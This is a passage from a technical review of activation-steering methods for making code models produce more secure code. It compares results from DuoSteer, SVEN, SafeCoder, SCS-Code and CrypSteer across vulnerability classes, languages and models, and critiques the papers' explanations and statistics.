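| Class | Vulnerability rate, original | Vulnerability rate, DuoSteer | C(1 − V), original | C(1 − V), DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| CWE-79 | 27.5% | 2.0% | 62.6 | 82.7 |
| CWE-94 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 22.5 | 36.3 |
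| CWE-295 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 58.3 | 63.0 |
| CWE-502 | 35.3% | 11.8% | 29.2 | 43.2 |

On Qwen, the score rose in all five classes, by 11.8 points on average, which is less than half the gain on Llama. Only the result for cross-site scripting was clearly significant (p = 0.014), and almost all of that gain came from the security vector, which alone gave a score of 82.3. The correctness vector added about 5 points to the average score, compared with about 16 on Llama. These settings were also tuned on the test tasks.

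On path traversal, DuoSteer reduced the vulnerability rate by 2.9 points, or two programs, on both Qwen and Llama. The models differed in correctness, which rose by 5.7 points on Qwen and fell by 11.5 on Llama. The paper presents path traversal as the main difference between the models, but bases this on the lower vulnerability rate on Qwen rather than on correctness.

### Why do some classes resist steering?

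After seeing their results, Yan and Yao proposed two explanations for the differences between classes. One is the kind of fix in the training pairs, and the other is the angle between the security and correctness vectors. The classes below are ordered by the original Llama model's vulnerability rate. In a restructured pair, the secure program reorganises the code moderately, without rewriting most of it.

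| Class | Original vulnerability rate | Change with DuoSteer, points | Restructured pairs | Most common type of fix | Cosine between the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-502 | 64.7% | −64.7 | 69.8% | Replace a call (71%) | −0.04 |
| CWE-79 | 54.9% | −51.0 | 62.8% | Add a check (44%) | −0.12 |
| CWE-94 | 51.0% | −13.8 | 67.9% | Replace a call (58%) | +0.15 |
| CWE-22 | 32.9% | −2.9 | 49.1% | Unclear (64%) | −0.20 |
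| CWE-295 | 5.9% | +1.9 | 40.5% | Unclear (58%) | +0.14 |

Under the first explanation, a vector works best when most pairs contain the same kind of fix. Most secure programs for unsafe deserialization replace a dangerous call, usually to Python's `pickle` library, with a safe one, so averaging these pairs should give a strong and consistent direction. The replacements for code injection vary more, which may be why that class improved less despite having the same main type of fix.

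Fixes for path traversal have little in common. One secure program in the dataset extracts only regular files from an archive. Another loads email templates through a library that restricts them to one folder, and a third stores product reviews in a database instead of in files. An average over such pairs of vulnerable and secure programs may not match any change that would make a particular program safe.

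Yan and Yao also report a rank correlation of −0.90 between the share of restructured pairs and the steered vulnerability rate, but the published figures give that value for the change in the rate, not the rate itself. They suggest that averaging pairs that differ in many places captures a general pattern, while averaging pairs with a single small edit produces a vector tied to particular words. But the correlation covers only five classes, and one in twelve possible orderings of them would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction. GPT-4.1 labeled the pairs, and its labels agreed substantially with a human's on a sample of 200.

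The Llama results better fit a simpler explanation, that steering has more room to reduce vulnerabilities that were common originally. The change in vulnerability follows the original rate exactly, and a model can't improve much on certificate validation if only three of its 51 programs are vulnerable before steering. This doesn't explain the Qwen results, though, where path traversal had the second-highest original rate but hardly improved, and certificate validation had ten vulnerable programs both before and after steering.

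A more basic problem with the explanation based on angles is that it gets the sign backwards. A negative cosine means that the correctness vector has a component pointing away from security. In the earlier example, adding the correctness vector (−0.2, 1) moves the model away from the security direction (1, 0). Yan and Yao instead say that when the two vectors point in somewhat opposite directions, the correctness vector contains a small component that improves security. The correctness vector could still improve security indirectly, through its effect on later layers, but the angle is no evidence of that. Path traversal, which has the most negative cosine, is also the exception to their rule.

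For path traversal, DuoSteer concludes that the security direction has little causal effect. But it silenced only the 256 heads with the best probes, and no probe for this class reached 65% accuracy, so the ranking may have been close to arbitrary. The influential heads could be among the 768 it never tested. Other steering has worked for this class. SVEN's prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 78% to 95%, though on different tasks and without checking whether the programs worked. Silencing all 1,024 heads for path traversal would show whether DuoSteer failed there because it steered the wrong heads.

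## Do the gains extend to vulnerability classes and languages outside the training data?

No training set covers every flaw, so developers will use a steered model on tasks unlike the examples behind its steering signal. Suppose researchers built the signal from SQL injection fixes in Python. They could then test four kinds of transfer:

- **New task:** another Python function that queries a database.
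- **New class:** a Python function that runs a shell command.
- **New language:** a JavaScript function that queries a database.
- **New class and language:** a JavaScript function that runs a shell command.

Most of the results so far concern new tasks in known classes. The experiments below go further.

| Method | Data behind the method | Test | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Nine classes, Python and C/C++ | 29 scenarios from 17 other classes, Python and C | New class |
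| SafeCoder | 25 classes, six languages | 15 Python scenarios from ten other classes | New class |
| SecVecCoder | SVEN's nine classes | 12 scenarios from four other classes | New class |
| SCS-Code | About 50 Python pairs | 119 CWEval tasks in five languages | A mixture, reported together |
| SQL injection vector for Phi-1.5 | 22 pairs of prompts | 18 prompts in several languages | New task and new language, reported together |

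He and Vechev rewrote three scenarios in SVEN's main test from C to Python because most training examples for those vulnerability classes were in Python. Two of the three concerned command injection, for which the training data had 204 programs in Python and eight in C/C++. If left in C, those two scenarios would have shown how well the prefix works in a language with very few training examples for that class.

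### SVEN on 17 new classes

He and Vechev tested CodeGen-2.7B on two sets of scenarios from vulnerability classes outside the training data. On 12 scenarios from four classes, the secure prefix raised the security rate from 53.4% to 77.1%. On 17 scenarios from 13 other classes, it raised the rate from 49.1% to 57.3%. In relative terms, the prefix reduced the share of insecure programs by about 51% in the first set and 16% in the second, compared with 81% on the trained classes.

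The next table shows where the gains occurred. "No clear gain" includes scenarios that improved slightly.

| Class | Scenarios | Effect of the secure prefix |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-119, buffer overflow | 3 | Clear gain on one |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | 3 | Clear gain on all three |
| CWE-732, incorrect file permissions | 3 | No clear gain, and a loss of 19.9 points on one |
| CWE-798, hard-coded credentials | 3 | Clear gain on two |
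| CWE-20, improper input validation | 2 | No clear gain |
| CWE-94, code injection | 1 | No clear gain |
| CWE-116, improper output escaping | 1 | Clear gain |
| CWE-117, log injection | 1 | No clear gain |
| CWE-209, sensitive data in error messages | 1 | No clear gain |
| CWE-215, sensitive data in debugging code | 1 | No clear gain |
| CWE-312, unencrypted storage of sensitive data | 1 | Clear gain |
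| CWE-327, weak cryptography | 2 | Clear gain on one |
| CWE-377, insecure temporary file | 1 | No clear gain |
| CWE-611, XML external entities | 1 | Clear gain |
| CWE-643, XPath injection | 1 | No clear gain |
| CWE-777, regular expression injection | 2 | No clear gain |
| CWE-918, server-side request forgery | 2 | Clear gain on one |

Only 11 of the 29 scenarios improved clearly, so the averages combine scenarios where the prefix helped a lot with scenarios where it did almost nothing. If the others hardly changed, the scenarios that improved gained an average of about 50 points in the smaller set and 28 in the larger one.

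The vulnerable prefix transferred less well. It lowered the security rate by 22.3 points on the trained classes, but by only 8.7 and 4.3 points on the two sets of new classes.

These scenarios had no unit tests. He and Vechev chose scenarios in the larger set partly because the models' code for them looked plausible, but they did not measure how often it worked. The gains look smaller where researchers have run functional tests on new classes. SecVecCoder raised StarCoder2-7B's joint rate on such classes by only 2 points, and DeepGuard lowered a Qwen model's joint rate by 3 points.

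### Why might a fix carry over?

Many classes of vulnerability arise because a program trusts text from a user. A model that learns to distrust such text could apply the habit to classes missing from its training data. But writing the fix often takes knowledge of a particular library, such as which argument makes an XML parser ignore external files, and a model can't get that knowledge from caution alone.

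SVEN's results fit this explanation only in part. XPath is a language for searching XML documents, and XPath injection closely resembles SQL injection, the class with the most training examples. If a general habit were enough, XPath injection should have improved, but it didn't. Log injection didn't improve either, even though its fix is simple. The prefix did help with parsing XML safely and hashing a password, which depend on choosing the right option or algorithm. Some scenarios may have had little room to improve because the original model already handled them well.

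He and Vechev offer a more specific explanation for the gain on unsafe deserialization. The secure prefix made the model more likely to load YAML files with `yaml.safe_load`. The training data contains no calls to this function but does contain other functions whose names begin with `safe_`. The prefix may therefore have made the model more likely to generate names with that beginning, whatever the task.

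A preference for names containing `safe_` helps only where a library's developers chose such a name. Python's safe substitute for `eval`, when the input is plain data, is `ast.literal_eval`, and the preference would not lead a model to it. SVEN brought no clear gain on code injection, which is consistent with this explanation, but one scenario is not enough to confirm it.

The improvement on hard-coded credentials is harder to explain by a function name. The original model often checked whether the password was "admin". With the secure prefix, it was more likely to read the correct password from a configuration file. This removes the flaw that the CodeQL query detects, but the code in the published example compares the user's password directly with the one in the file. The file must therefore contain the password in plain text, which is a different class of weakness that a test for hard-coded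 credentials can miss.

Some of these gains may have little to do with security training. He et al. tested StarCoder-1B on the same three YAML scenarios. The original model's code was secure about 31% of the time. After ordinary instruction tuning, with no security examples, all of its code was secure. The tuned model's prompts also added a written description of the task, which may explain part of the improvement. But if a model can switch to the safe loader without security training, SVEN's gain on this class is weak evidence that what the prefix learned about security transferred. A prefix trained on ordinary code would have been a useful control.

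### SafeCoder on classes its data did not cover

He et al. compared instruction tuning with and without SafeCoder, their fine-tuning method, on vulnerability classes inside and outside the training data. Each table cell gives the security rate without SafeCoder, then with it.

| Model | Main test, trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% → 92.1% | 61.4% → 57.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% → 91.2% | 49.3% → 50.4% |
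| Phi-2, 2.7B | 69.9% → 90.9% | 63.3% → 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% → 89.6% | 57.7% → 67.4% |

SafeCoder raised the rate of secure code by an average of 25.3 percentage points on the vulnerability classes it was trained on and 1.6 points on new ones. Only Mistral-7B improved noticeably on the new classes, and its gain is equivalent to one or two of the 15 test scenarios changing from always insecure to always secure. Jingxuan He and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder does not generalise strongly across classes.

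This does not show that a prefix transfers better than fine-tuning. The new-class scenarios came from SVEN's evaluation, but SafeCoder's larger training set already included several of those classes, such as unsafe deserialization and buffer overflow, so the researchers had to leave them out. The excluded classes contained seven of the 11 scenarios where SVEN had clearly helped, so SafeCoder was tested mostly on scenarios where SVEN had also done little.

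A second experiment trained SafeCoder on SVEN's data alone and tested it on all 60 of SafeCoder's main scenarios. Based on a comparison of the published lists, 42 of these scenarios were not part of SVEN's main test. Of those, 12 have a class from SVEN's data in a new language, 14 have a new class in Python or C, and 16 have both a new class and a new language. StarCoder-1B's security rate was 74.1%, compared with 62.9% without security training and 92.1% with the full dataset. Phi-2's was 69.2%, slightly below its 69.9% without security training. He and colleagues report that the version trained on less data did poorly on classes missing from it. The averages don't show whether new languages were as difficult as new classes.

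Adding examples may be easier than relying on transfer. The full dataset had only six fixes for path traversal in JavaScript, four in Ruby and 15 in Java, and the researchers repeated examples from small groups during training. SafeCoder raised the share of StarCoder-1B's code that was secure from 0% to 99–100% on the path traversal scenarios in these languages. The dataset also had path traversal fixes in Python and C/C++, which may have helped, so the experiment doesn't show that four examples would be enough on their own.

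### Security vectors for Python, C/C++ and Java

If a steering vector represents security itself, it should be the same in every language. Both programs in a pair are in the same language, so subtracting their activations should remove anything specific to that language. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* tests this by computing separate vectors for Python, C/C++ and Java. The table gives their cosine similarities at layer 15.

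| Model | Python and C/C++ | Python and Java | C/C++ and Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The vectors for different languages are very similar, especially in the three models trained specifically on code. Java's vector differs most, though one might expect C's to, since Java and Python both manage memory automatically and C does not. Wendlinger and colleagues suspect that the Java examples cause the difference. These examples are generally longer, and their secure and insecure versions differ in length by about 159 characters on average, so the Java vector may include differences unrelated to security.

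Some of the similarity may come from the dataset, since all three vectors come from CyberNative, whose synthetic pairs probably share a style across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Python vector was more similar to the C/C++ vector from the same dataset than to Python vectors from other datasets, as the similarities between Python datasets reported earlier were all 0.75 or lower. StarCoder2-7B shows no such effect, since its Python vectors were at least as similar across datasets as its vectors for different languages were within CyberNative.

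The multiple-choice format alone can't explain the similarity, because the correctness vector came from the same format and was almost perpendicular to the Python security vector in Llama-3.1-8B.

Similar vectors should have similar effects, but only steering can confirm this. Wendlinger and colleagues used the Python vector in all their benchmark tests, including the C/C++ tasks in CodeGuard+ and the C, C++, Go and JavaScript tasks in CWEval. They did not try the C/C++ or Java vector on Python tasks. Neither benchmark includes Java, where the similarity was lowest, so it's unclear whether the Python vector works there.

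On CWEval, the joint rate rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points. Three of the four models produced slightly fewer working programs, but the share of working programs that withstood the simulated attacks rose from 40–47% to 45–52%, depending on the model. Because these attacks run the code, the result doesn't depend on how well an analyzer supports each language.

The published results combine all five languages, so the vector may have helped only in Python. If the tasks were split evenly between the languages, an overall gain of 3.3 points from Python alone would require a gain of about 16 points in Python. That is well above the best gain on CodeGuard+, 7.5 points, so the vector probably had some effect in other languages on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the two models that improved most. An improvement in Python alone could explain CodeLlama-7B's gain of 1.1 points.

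CWEval also mixes new languages with new classes. It covers 31 classes, and a vector built from about 50 pairs can reflect at most one or two examples of each. The gains could therefore include transfer to new classes, but we can't tell how much from the combined results.

The vector may also represent something broader than secure code. Wendlinger and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for advice on planning an event and added the vector at three times its normal strength. The answer put more emphasis on a safe venue and compliance with local regulations. If the vector represents safety in general, that would help explain why it transfers between languages, but this is a single example, and the effect was weaker at lower strengths.

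### A SQL injection vector in Phi-1.5

The SQL injection vector mentioned earlier is a narrower test of transfer between languages. An individual researcher computed it as a side project for Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter Microsoft model, using 22 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt leads to safe code and the other to unsafe code. The published examples are in Python.

The researcher tested the vector on 18 function-completion prompts in languages including Python, C++, C#, JavaScript and PHP. Some prompts contained hints that encouraged vulnerable code. Adding the vector at layer 23 raised the number of safe completions from six (33%) to 15 (83%). The researcher used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the code as safe or unsafe, and checked its classifications for that layer by hand.

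Each language had only three or four prompts on average, and the overall rate includes Python. The judge also had instructions to ignore syntax errors, so a completion could count as safe even if it didn't work.

In one C# example, the function should find the employees in a given department. The original model pasted the department's name into the SQL command, while the steered model wrote a question mark in its place. But the steered model also limited the result to one employee, so the function could not return a whole department. At twice the steering strength, the model filled the command with question marks.

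The question mark is typical of the Python library in the training prompts, whereas the usual C# library for SQL Server uses named placeholders that begin with `@`. The vector may have made the question mark more likely in every language without encoding how each language separates data from commands. This resembles SVEN's apparent tendency to generate `safe_`. Making one token more likely can be enough when two libraries use the same notation, but the code may fail when they don't.

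### General evidence on steering vectors

Research on other behaviours also suggests that transfer is hard to predict. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, even when the inputs resembled the examples used to build it. Many vectors still worked after reasonable changes to the prompt, but those for several concepts did not. Part of the effect also came from biases unrelated to the concept, such as a preference for one answer option. SCS-Code reduces the risk of that bias by varying which letter labels the secure program.

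*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three steering methods transfer between models, using up to 36 models from 14 families. The original experiments had used only a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. These results show the risk of generalising from six models, particularly when the largest has 16 billion parameters. They don't predict how often SCS-Code would fail, because the methods tested differ from those used for secure code.

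### What counts as new?

A CWE number is a poor guide to how different two flaws are. CWE-119, buffer overflow, is a broader entry that includes out-of-bounds reads and writes, both of which were in SVEN's training data. The only buffer overflow scenario that clearly improved involves indexing a fixed array. SVEN's out-of-bounds read scenarios also involve array indexing, and the fix is the same bounds check. Similarly, escaping output (CWE-116) is the usual remedy for cross-site scripting, which was also in the training data. Transfer to file permissions or error messages would be more impressive, but SVEN brought no clear gain on either.

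Nine of the 13 classes in SVEN's larger set have only one scenario. Sampling 25 programs ten times shows how consistently the model completes that one prompt, but gives little evidence about the rest of the class. Where a class has two or three scenarios, the results often differ between them. The prefix clearly improved one of the two server-side request forgery scenarios but had no such effect on the other, although both involve requesting a URL that depends on outside data. Testing only one of them could have led to either conclusion about the whole class, depending on which was chosen.

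Researchers can reduce both problems by grouping vulnerability classes that share a fix, excluding the whole group when they build the steering signal, and testing several tasks from that group. Comparing the results with those from a second signal built with the group included would show how much the missing examples matter. Such exclusion tests exist for cryptographic code, where the classes are more closely related.

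Even a vulnerability class or language carefully excluded from the steering data still appears in the model's own training data. Code models learn from large collections of public code, which contain safe YAML loaders and parameterised queries in all the popular languages. SVEN's prefix only had to make CodeGen more likely to use `yaml.safe_load`, which was already in CodeGen's training data. A steering vector derived from Python code can work in JavaScript because the model was trained on both languages and may represent them in similar ways. The same vector might have much less effect in a language that was rare in the model's training data, or for a library released after that training ended.

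## Can one direction serve many vulnerability types and languages at once?

DuoSteer, the mixture of corrections and Surgical Repair all use a separate vector for each vulnerability class, so a developer or a probe has to work out which one a task needs. SCS-Code always adds the same vector, but its benchmarks mix classes and languages, which makes it hard to tell where the gains come from. *Many Repairs, One Direction* tests a shared vector under more controlled conditions. Tianhe Lu and colleagues at the University of Auckland developed CrypSteer for one family of flaws, the misuse of cryptographic APIs. Programs call these library functions to encrypt data, hash it or generate random values.

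### Pairs that differ in one decision

SVEN's pairs come from real security fixes, and most of DuoSteer's differ in many places. Each pair in CrypSteer's dataset differs in a single decision about cryptography, as in this Python example:

```python
# insecure
digest = hashes.Hash(hashes.SHA1())
digest.update(message)
result = digest.finalize()

# secure
digest = hashes.Hash(hashes.SHA256())
digest.update(message)
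result = digest.finalize()
```

Both programs compute a short fingerprint of a message. SHA-1 is unsafe because attackers can create two different files with the same fingerprint. The dataset covers ten such categories of misuse:

| What the program has to choose | Insecure version | Secure version |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Fixed text in the code | Random |
| Encryption mode | ECB, which encrypts identical blocks identically | CBC, which chains the blocks together |
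| Initialisation vector, the starting value for CBC | Constant | Random |
| Length of an RSA key | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
| Random number generator | General-purpose | Cryptographic |
| Salt, a value combined with a password when deriving a key | Constant | Random |
| Number of iterations when deriving a key | 100 | 100,000 |
| Password | Written in the code | Read from the environment |
| Hash function | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
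| Message authentication code, a tag that reveals tampering | Based on MD5 | Based on SHA-256 |

Five GPT models wrote 12,000 original programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, with 300 for each of the 40 combinations of language and category. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote each program as a secure and an insecure version in each of four forms, which produced 48,000 pairs. The forms differ in whether the code stores the sensitive value in a variable or puts it directly into the call, and whether it creates that value on the spot or gets it from a helper function.

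Automatic checks confirmed that each insecure program contained only the intended flaw, and Lu inspected 3% of the programs by hand. With such controlled pairs, a difference in activations is more likely to relate to security, but the programs are less varied than code that developers write.

### Fixes are similar across languages but not across categories

Lu and colleagues represented each program by the average of the model's activations over its tokens, leaving out the import lines. For each original program, they subtracted the insecure version's average from the secure version's in each of the four forms, then averaged the four differences to get one repair vector.

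They then averaged the 300 repair vectors for each combination of language and category, which gave 40 directions per model. The table compares these directions using cosine similarity. "Correctly matched" is the number of directions whose category was the same as the most similar category in the other three languages. Guessing would get about four right.

| Model | Same category, different languages | Different categories, same language | Correctly matched, of 40 | Longest repair vectors relative to shortest |
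|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 40 | 19.2 times |
| CodeGemma-7B | 0.67 | 0.11 | 40 | 22.5 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.10 | 38 | 14.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.69 | 0.12 | 38 | 14.3 times |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | 0.65 | 0.11 | 38 | 16.2 times |

(All five are the instruction-tuned versions. The lengths are averages for each combination of language and category.)

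The vulnerability category accounts for 64 to 72% of the variation among the 40 directions, and the language for about 5%. Replacing SHA-1 in Java therefore changes the activations in much the same way as replacing it in Python, but quite differently from lengthening an RSA key in Java. All six matching errors involved random number generators. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* also found similar security vectors across languages, but each of its vectors combined many kinds of flaw, so it could not compare the effects of language and flaw type.

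### How dissimilar fixes can share a direction

With cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13 between categories, a shared direction may seem unlikely. But vectors can be almost perpendicular and still have a small part in common. Suppose activations held four numbers, and three fixes had these repair vectors:

| Fix | Repair vector |
|---|---|
| Replace the hash function | (1, 3, 0, 0) |
| Lengthen the RSA key | (1, 0, 3, 0) |
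| Remove the password from the code | (1, 0, 0, 3) |

Each vector has length √10, and the dot product of any two is 1, so their cosine similarity is 1/10 = 0.1. The direction (1, 0, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each of the three. Adding it moves the model slightly and equally toward every fix.

Lu and colleagues computed a shared direction from 70% of the original programs and compared it with the repair vectors of the other 30%. The average cosine was between 0.32 and 0.34, depending on the model, and 89 to 98% of the repair vectors had a positive cosine. The average was positive in 38 of the 40 combinations of language and category for Llama, and in all 40 for DeepSeek. The shared direction is therefore not limited to a few closely related categories, although most of each repair vector lies outside it.

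### Building the direction

The simplest shared direction is the average of all the repair vectors, which for matched pairs equals the difference in means. But long vectors dominate this average. If the hash vector in the example were 20 times longer, (20, 60, 0, 0), the average would be about (7.3, 20, 1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.997 with the hash fix but only 0.15 with each of the others.

CrypSteer first scales every repair vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ to a length of 1:

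$$\mathbf{u}_i = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

The average of the three scaled vectors in the example points along (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.63 with each fix.

Instead of stopping at this average, CrypSteer applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors. The first component is the direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 that maximises

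$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})^2$$

where N is 12,000. Each later component maximises the same quantity but must be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Many applications subtract the average vector from the data before this step. CrypSteer doesn't, because that would remove what the fixes have in common. In the example, the first number is the same in all three vectors, so subtracting the average would turn it into zero.

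The formula squares each product, so a direction and its opposite get the same score. A direction that helps some categories and harms others can therefore outscore one that helps them all. Suppose one direction has a cosine of 0.6 with half the repair vectors and −0.6 with the rest, while another has a cosine of 0.4 with all of them. The first scores 0.36 and the second 0.16, but adding the first would steer against half the repair vectors.

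CrypSteer therefore considers 20 candidates, the first ten components in both orientations. It scores each candidate by the number of categories whose repair vectors have a positive average cosine with that candidate, and selects the one with the highest score. It breaks ties by choosing the candidate with the highest average cosine in its worst category. This procedure selected the first component in four models and the second in Qwen2.5-7B.

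### Adding it to the model

Lu and colleagues steer each model at one layer. They chose the layer by testing linear probes on programs from a category or language missing from the probes' training data. The selected layers were in the middle or upper middle of each model, where the probes' average AUROC was 0.78 to 0.82. Yan and Yao found that the best layer for probes depended on the vulnerability class, and Sandoval places the failure in the final layer. CrypSteer's results show that one intermediate layer can work for ten categories, but the experiment didn't include steering at other layers.

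At the last token of the prompt and at every generated token, the activation changes as follows:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\sigma\,\mathbf{v}$$

The scalar σ measures how far the programs' average activations typically lie from their overall mean. It is 1.45 for Llama and 17.58 for Qwen2.5-Coder. With α = 1, the shift has length σ, which adjusts for the difference in scale between models.

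### Results on five models

The test had 200 prompts, five for each combination of language and category. Each model wrote 30 programs per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, for a total of 6,000 programs with steering and 6,000 without.

A program counted as secure only if every call relevant to the targeted category followed fixed rules, such as using an RSA key of at least 2,048 bits. Programs whose security the evaluator could not determine did not count. An empty program should therefore not count as secure, which avoids a common problem with security rates. Some rules were lenient, though. Deriving a key from a password with 1,000 iterations counted as secure, although current guidance generally recommends hundreds of thousands.

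Lu and colleagues checked structural validity instead of running functional tests. A program is structurally valid if it parses or compiles, imports libraries that exist, and calls the required operations with suitable arguments in a connected sequence. Such a program can still encrypt the wrong data. The share of programs that are both secure and structurally valid, called the secure-valid rate here, is therefore not a joint rate as defined earlier.

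| Model | Security rate | Structurally valid | Secure-valid rate | Security rate, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% → 77.1% | 72.7% → 69.5% | 47.5% → 57.2% | 33.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3% → 56.7% | 37.9% → 39.3% | 21.3% → 26.5% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% → 67.0% | 74.7% → 72.0% | 44.8% → 50.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2% → 69.5% | 73.8% → 72.2% | 50.6% → 52.9% | 50.4% |
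| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% → 68.7% | 89.1% → 86.9% | 55.8% → 60.9% | 50.8% |

Steering raised the security rate by 5.28 to 15.00 points and the secure-valid rate by 2.32 to 9.67 points. The secure-valid rate rose because a larger share of valid programs were secure. On Llama, for example, that share rose from 65% to 82%, while fewer programs were valid. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gain in the secure-valid rate was statistically significant on four models but not on Qwen2.5-Coder.

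Subtracting the vector made all five models write less secure code. This suggests that the vector's direction matters, but the researchers did not test a random vector as a control.

The security rate rose in 48 of the 50 combinations of model and vulnerability category, and in all 20 combinations of model and language. Averaged over the five models, it rose most for iteration counts (14.4 points) and RSA keys (13.7), and least for random number generators (3.1). By language, the average gain ranged from 6.7 points in C# to 16.4 in Java.

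The secure-valid rate was less consistent, falling in eight of the 50 combinations of model and category, and in TypeScript on both Qwen models. The largest drop was from 81.0% to 70.0%, for Qwen2.5-7B on message authentication codes. The original model's security rate in that category was already 93.5%, so steering had little room to improve it.

The researchers also tried strengths of 0.5 and 2. Moderate steering improved both the security rate and the secure-valid rate, but doubling the strength from 1 to 2 made more programs invalid and lowered the secure-valid rate in four of the five models.

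It is unknown whether the valid programs work. The prompts did not specify a common way to call the generated code, so one set of tests could not run all the solutions to a task. In an exploratory review of 500 outputs, only 76 were suitable for reusable tests. Specifying the interface in the prompt, as CodeGuard+ and CWEval do, would have made functional testing easier.

### How much does the method add to plain averaging?

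Lu and colleagues compared CrypSteer with three kinds of average. The first was the plain average of all repair vectors, and the second was the average after scaling each vector to the same length. The third was a separate average for each combination of language and category, giving 40 steering vectors per model. All the resulting vectors had the same length and were tested at the same strength and layer. The table gives secure-valid rates.

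| Model | Unsteered | 40 separate averages | Plain average | Average of scaled vectors | CrypSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 52.3% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 21.3% | 25.7% | 24.3% | 26.0% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 50.6% | 51.9% | 51.4% | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 60.9% |

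The plain average raised the secure-valid rate by 3.7 points across the five models. Scaling the vectors added another 1.6 points, and SVD with component selection added about 0.25 more. None of the differences between CrypSteer and the scaled average was statistically significant on this measure.

Evaluator errors could also obscure such small differences. Lu manually labelled 600 outputs and agreed with the evaluator on security for 97.3% of them and on validity for 98.5%. Using the manual labels changed the comparisons by up to 1.5 points, more than the gap between CrypSteer and the scaled average for any model. A developer could reasonably use the scaled average, which is simpler to compute.

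More surprisingly, a single shared direction did at least as well as 40 specialised ones. The difference was statistically significant only on Llama, but the shared direction is easier to use, so it would be preferable even if they performed equally well. Lu and colleagues suggest that a vector from one narrow group of programs includes details of how those programs use the library, and that averaging over many groups removes these details. In the example, most of the length of (1, 3, 0, 0) comes from one particular fix. Steering strongly in that direction might make the model write code resembling the training programs even when the task calls for something else.

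Random number generators account for about two fifths of CrypSteer's average lead over the specialised vectors. In this category, the specialised vectors made all five models less secure than they were without steering, while CrypSteer made them slightly more secure. Choosing a separate steering strength for each category might have improved the specialised vectors, because the best strength for a shared direction may not be the best for a narrow one.

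### Comparison with SCS-Code and Surgical Repair vectors

Lu and colleagues also tested whether repair vectors are a better source for a shared direction than the data used by two earlier methods. For SCS-Code, they put their 48,000 pairs into its multiple-choice format. For Surgical Repair, they wrote 144 pairs of contrasting instructions and averaged the activation differences into one vector. Each table cell shows the security rate followed by the secure-valid rate, both in percent.

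| Model | Unsteered | SCS-Code vector | Surgical Repair vector | CrypSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 / 47.5 | 75.5 / 58.5 | 66.6 / 50.6 | 77.1 / 57.2 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3 / 21.3 | 51.5 / 25.0 | 51.2 / 23.8 | 56.7 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 / 44.8 | 63.2 / 50.1 | 60.3 / 45.1 | 67.0 / 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2 / 50.6 | 65.4 / 51.4 | 64.4 / 51.0 | 69.5 / 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 / 55.8 | 62.2 / 55.0 | 63.4 / 56.6 | 68.7 / 60.9 |

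CrypSteer had the highest security rate on every model. Its lead in the secure-valid rate was smaller, and its lead over the SCS-Code vector was statistically significant only on DeepSeek. On Llama, the SCS-Code vector had a slightly higher secure-valid rate because more of its programs were valid.

This comparison tests the vectors rather than the complete methods. All three used CrypSteer's layer and a strength of 1, whereas SCS-Code normally selects its own layer and Surgical Repair uses separate vectors in the final layer. The SCS-Code vector hardly affected DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite here, although Wendlinger and colleagues had their largest gain on a model of that name. The shared settings may explain this discrepancy, but the tasks also differed.

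### Programs with several risks

A shared direction avoids the interference that Sandoval suggests might occur between separate vectors, but its effect could still be unpredictable when several flaws occur at once.

To test this, Lu and colleagues wrote a program in each language with ten operations, one for each category. Each operation had a secure and an insecure version, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For every combination, they measured how far the activations lay along the shared direction. They tried to predict these positions from just 11 programs: the one with all ten flaws and the ten with a single flaw fixed. For example, if fixing the hash function moves the activations by 0.2 and fixing the key moves them by 0.3, fixing both should move them by 0.5.

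These predictions were mostly accurate, with a median R² of 0.968 (1 is a perfect prediction). The lowest was 0.615, for TypeScript programs in CodeGemma. The effects of separate fixes therefore largely add up in the activations.

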